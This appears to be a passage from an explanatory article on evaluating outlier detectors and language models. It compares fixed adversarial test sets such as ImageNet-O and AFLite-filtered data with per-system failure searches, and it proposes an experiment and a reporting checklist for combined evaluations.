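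Even a search meant to find attacks has to resemble what attackers would do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared prompts in public safety benchmarks with prompts from ordinary use of language models. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the ordinary prompts. The paper concludes that finding no failures on such a benchmark is not evidence about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. It notes that the benchmark prompts might still be close to real attacks, but identifies no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

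### ImageNet-O and the model that selected it

ImageNet-O is a fixed test set produced by a search. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) started with a larger version of ImageNet and deleted the 1,000 familiar classes. They kept the images that a ResNet-50, a widely used network, confidently assigned to one of those classes, then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand.

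They scored networks by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers flagged. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of outliers in the test, here 2,000 of 12,000 images, or 16.7%. All the networks in the table used the confidence score, and none was used to select the images.

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
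|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2% |
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a Vision Transformer | 24.8% |

The images clearly transferred to other models. Of the 27 networks and variants that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, ten scored below chance, and the best was not far above it. This is good evidence that image classifiers share blind spots, so misses found with one model can be useful for testing another.

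The test set is still unfair to the model used to select its images. Galil and colleagues found that ResNet-50 came last on ImageNet-O among their 525 classifiers, and they call the set strongly biased. In the table, though, the newly trained ResNet-50 did slightly better than AlexNet and ResNet-18. If Galil and colleagues tested the same public ResNet-50 that was used to select the images, or a close copy, the set mainly handicaps those trained weights, not every network with that design. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two papers used different measures and networks.

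A test set made only of one detector's misses biases the comparison against that detector. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of outliers, and their misses are unrelated. On a test set of A's misses, A has a miss rate of 100% and B has a miss rate of 10%, so B appears ten times as good even though the two are equal. Real detectors share some misses, which makes the gap smaller, but A's miss rate remains 100% however good A is.

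A set like this also becomes easier over time. By 2023, the large Vision Transformers that Mukhoti and colleagues tested did well on ImageNet-O. This may be because detection has improved in general, or only because newer networks make different mistakes than ResNet-50 does.

### The dispute over adversarial data in language tasks

Researchers who test language models have studied this problem more thoroughly. Dynabench is a web platform where people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, and other people confirm the correct answers. After each round, the organisers can retrain the model and start again. On the first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of all examples were confirmed as model errors. These figures show how often people succeeded in fooling the model, so they shouldn't be read as its error rate in ordinary use.

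Kiela and colleagues accept that their method may produce unnatural examples, that writers may keep probing one weakness, and that the data may depend too much on the target model. They recommend using several different models as targets and testing on every round together with good static sets. They also acknowledge that the method is more expensive. An example in ANLI, an earlier adversarial collection, cost about $1 to write and check, compared with roughly $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary collections.

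Bowman and Dahl object more strongly, arguing that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the target model rather than fewer errors, as detector B did above. The collection also omits tests of skills the target model has already mastered, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal that a new model lacked them.

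In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 language models on test sets filtered with AFLite. This method trains many simple classifiers on one model's features and removes the examples that most of them get right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one full test set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model.

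The models' ranking on the filtered sets changed with the model used for filtering, and that model usually fell several places. Part of this instability is probably noise, since the scores fell in a narrow range near chance, where small differences can change the order. Filtering also disproportionately kept examples on which human annotators disagreed. On sets written by people, Phang and colleagues again saw signs that the target model's performance fell most, but they had too few such sets for a firm conclusion.

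The best controlled evidence comes from a randomised experiment on training data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions about short passages either with a model, earning a bonus for each question that fooled it, or without one. Networks trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than networks trained on the ordinary questions, but worse on most of 12 question collections from other sources.

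They also trained one version of the network RoBERTa on questions that had fooled a model and another on ordinary questions. The adversarially trained version gave more exactly correct answers on all three adversarial tests, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The ordinary version did better by 6.5 points on a test of new ordinary questions, and on 11 of the 12 outside collections. The exception, DROP, was collected adversarially. Someone who used the adversarial tests to choose between the two versions would therefore have picked the worse one for almost every outside collection.

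This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and each had an advantage on tests that resembled its training data. The outside collections were not chosen for being hazardous. Still, the result shows that an adversarial test can predict a ranking less accurately than an ordinary test.

The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. Bowman and Dahl would combine a conventional benchmark with occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find failures in each system. Searching each system afresh avoids the unfairness of testing them all on inputs chosen because one of them failed. Their objections therefore apply more to ImageNet-O than to a search like Yoon and colleagues', which starts again for each detector.

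### The nearest evidence for novelty detectors

We found no study that scored the same novelty detectors with both a fixed test set and a search, then compared the results with hazardous shifts that were withheld or appeared later.

For each classifier, Galil and colleagues sorted new classes from the larger ImageNet by the average confidence the classifier gave to 150 images of each class. They formed groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty and tested the classifier on 50 other images per class. The hardest level comes from a search for that classifier's worst classes, but the search was limited to classes already in the dataset.

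The ranking of classifiers at the median difficulty level had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking at the 80th percentile of difficulty and 0.89 with that at the 90th, but only 0.58 with the ranking at the hardest level. The correlation between the rankings at the easiest and hardest levels was 0.38. Outliers of ordinary difficulty therefore predicted the ranking on fairly hard outliers well, but not the ranking on each classifier's worst. A search for the worst case alone would have the same weakness, since its ranking would predict the ranking on ordinary outliers equally poorly.

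The same hazard can be harder for one detector than for another. Across classifiers, most of the new classes appeared at every level of difficulty. Suppose classifier A has an AUROC of 0.60 on its own hardest classes and B has 0.55 on its own. Galil and colleagues point out that A must then beat B on B's hardest classes, since A scores at least 0.60 on any group. But B could score 0.90 on A's hardest classes, and if the next hazard resembles those, B is the better choice. A team can use a worst-case search to find which detector has the better minimum score, but not which will do better on a particular hazard.

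All these correlations are across networks and use the confidence score and images from a single source. Galil and colleagues warn that the agreement between levels holds only when the scoring method stays the same.

Predicting the miss rate is probably harder. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tested ways to predict classifiers' accuracy on changed images. Some methods that reduced prediction error for artificial changes could increase it for natural ones. ImageNet-A, a companion to ImageNet-O made of familiar objects that fooled ResNet-50, was especially hard to predict. Every method did better on it after calibration on natural changes. The study predicted classification errors, not misses, but it suggests that results from one kind of change can mislead a team about the error rate under another.

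### An experiment that would decide

An experiment with ten detectors and a set of hazards that the evaluators have not seen could settle the question. The steps below use the traffic-sign system as an example.

1. Freeze ten detectors, with each threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on the same familiar data. Include several that tie on the usual benchmarks.
2. Have a separate group build eight families of hazardous outliers in secret, such as shop signs, pictures of signs on lorries, camera faults and road signs from other countries.
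3. Spend the same total on each evaluation, counting labels, computing and people's time. If the total is $20,000, one fixed set can use all of it and serve all ten detectors, while the search has $2,000 for each detector.
4. Record each evaluation's ranking and predicted miss rates before anyone opens the hazard families.
5. Measure every detector's miss rate on every family. Calculate the rank correlation for each evaluation and the average error in its predicted miss rates.

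*ControlledShifts* (2026) offers an easy way to build some of the families. It uses recorded driving scenarios to test models that predict how road users will move. It describes each scenario by some characteristic, reserves for testing the scenarios where that characteristic is extreme, and trains only on the rest. The format and quality of the data stay the same, so only the chosen characteristic changes. This method can't produce a hazard that nobody recorded, so some new ones should also be photographed or staged for the secret group.

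To predict a miss rate from a search's yield, the experimenters would need to convert one into the other. After step 5, they could fit the conversion on seven families, use it to predict the miss rate for the eighth, and repeat this for each family. They should do the same for the fixed set, or the search would have an unfair advantage.

Adding a fixed set of deliberately hard outliers as a third arm of the detector experiment would show whether a search does better because its cases are hard or because it adapts to each detector. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar design to predict AI models' performance. It compares test items chosen at random, items selected all at once, and items selected one by one in response to earlier answers, and scores each approach on held-out items.

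Ten detectors are enough to find only a large difference, since a rank correlation across ten has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. More images per family would not help much, because the comparison depends on the number of different hazards to be predicted. If the two evaluations were equally good, one of them would still predict better in at least seven of the eight families about 7% of the time, and more often if the families resemble each other. Several independent searchers should also repeat the search, since a result that only one expert can produce would be of little use to other teams.

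### When a found miss stops being test evidence

Once a team uses a miss to train a detector or set its threshold, that miss can no longer be used to test the detector. Suppose a search finds 200 misses and the team lowers the threshold until the detector flags 190 of them. The team chose the threshold to produce that 95% detection rate, so the rate doesn't measure how well the detector would do on the next 200 images.

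If the team trains the detector on 20 photographs of bakery signs and tests it on 20 similar ones, a good result shows only that it has learned about bakery signs. Similarly, KataGo learned to stop the first ring shape used against it but still lost to new ones. The team should therefore divide the detector's misses by kind rather than by image, and keep some kinds entirely out of training.

If a team tests ten detectors on the same misses and picks the winner, part of the winner's lead is probably luck, so the team needs new cases to estimate the winning detector's miss rate fairly. Galil and colleagues avoided a similar bias by selecting difficult classes with one group of images and testing on another. If they had used the same images for both, classes that looked difficult only by chance would have exaggerated the problem.

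Old misses are still useful for checking that a later version hasn't lost an earlier repair. Kiela and colleagues compare this to software testing, where developers keep old tests after writing new ones. But the team should report these results separately, and run a new search against the repaired detector.

### What to report from a combined evaluation

A team that uses both methods should report the results separately, because combining misses from a search with misses from a fixed test set produces a percentage with no clear meaning.

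| Part of the evaluation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Detector | The exact version, its threshold and its false alarm rate on fresh familiar data |
| Fixed set | The miss rate for each kind of outlier, the number of images and how people checked them |
| Search | The search space, access, cost, number of searchers and stopping rule; the yield, the kinds of miss and the most harmful one |
| Disputed cases | How many apparent misses turned out to be familiar, invalid or unclear |
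| Random draws | The stated distribution of outliers and the miss rate with its upper bound |
| Withheld hazards | The miss rate for each family, and whether anyone had seen the family before |
| Reuse | Which misses the team used for training, for setting the threshold or for choosing the detector |

Reports need to describe unsuccessful searches in as much detail as successful ones. De la Jara and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst result alongside the average and repeating the evaluation whenever the familiar data or the underlying model changes.
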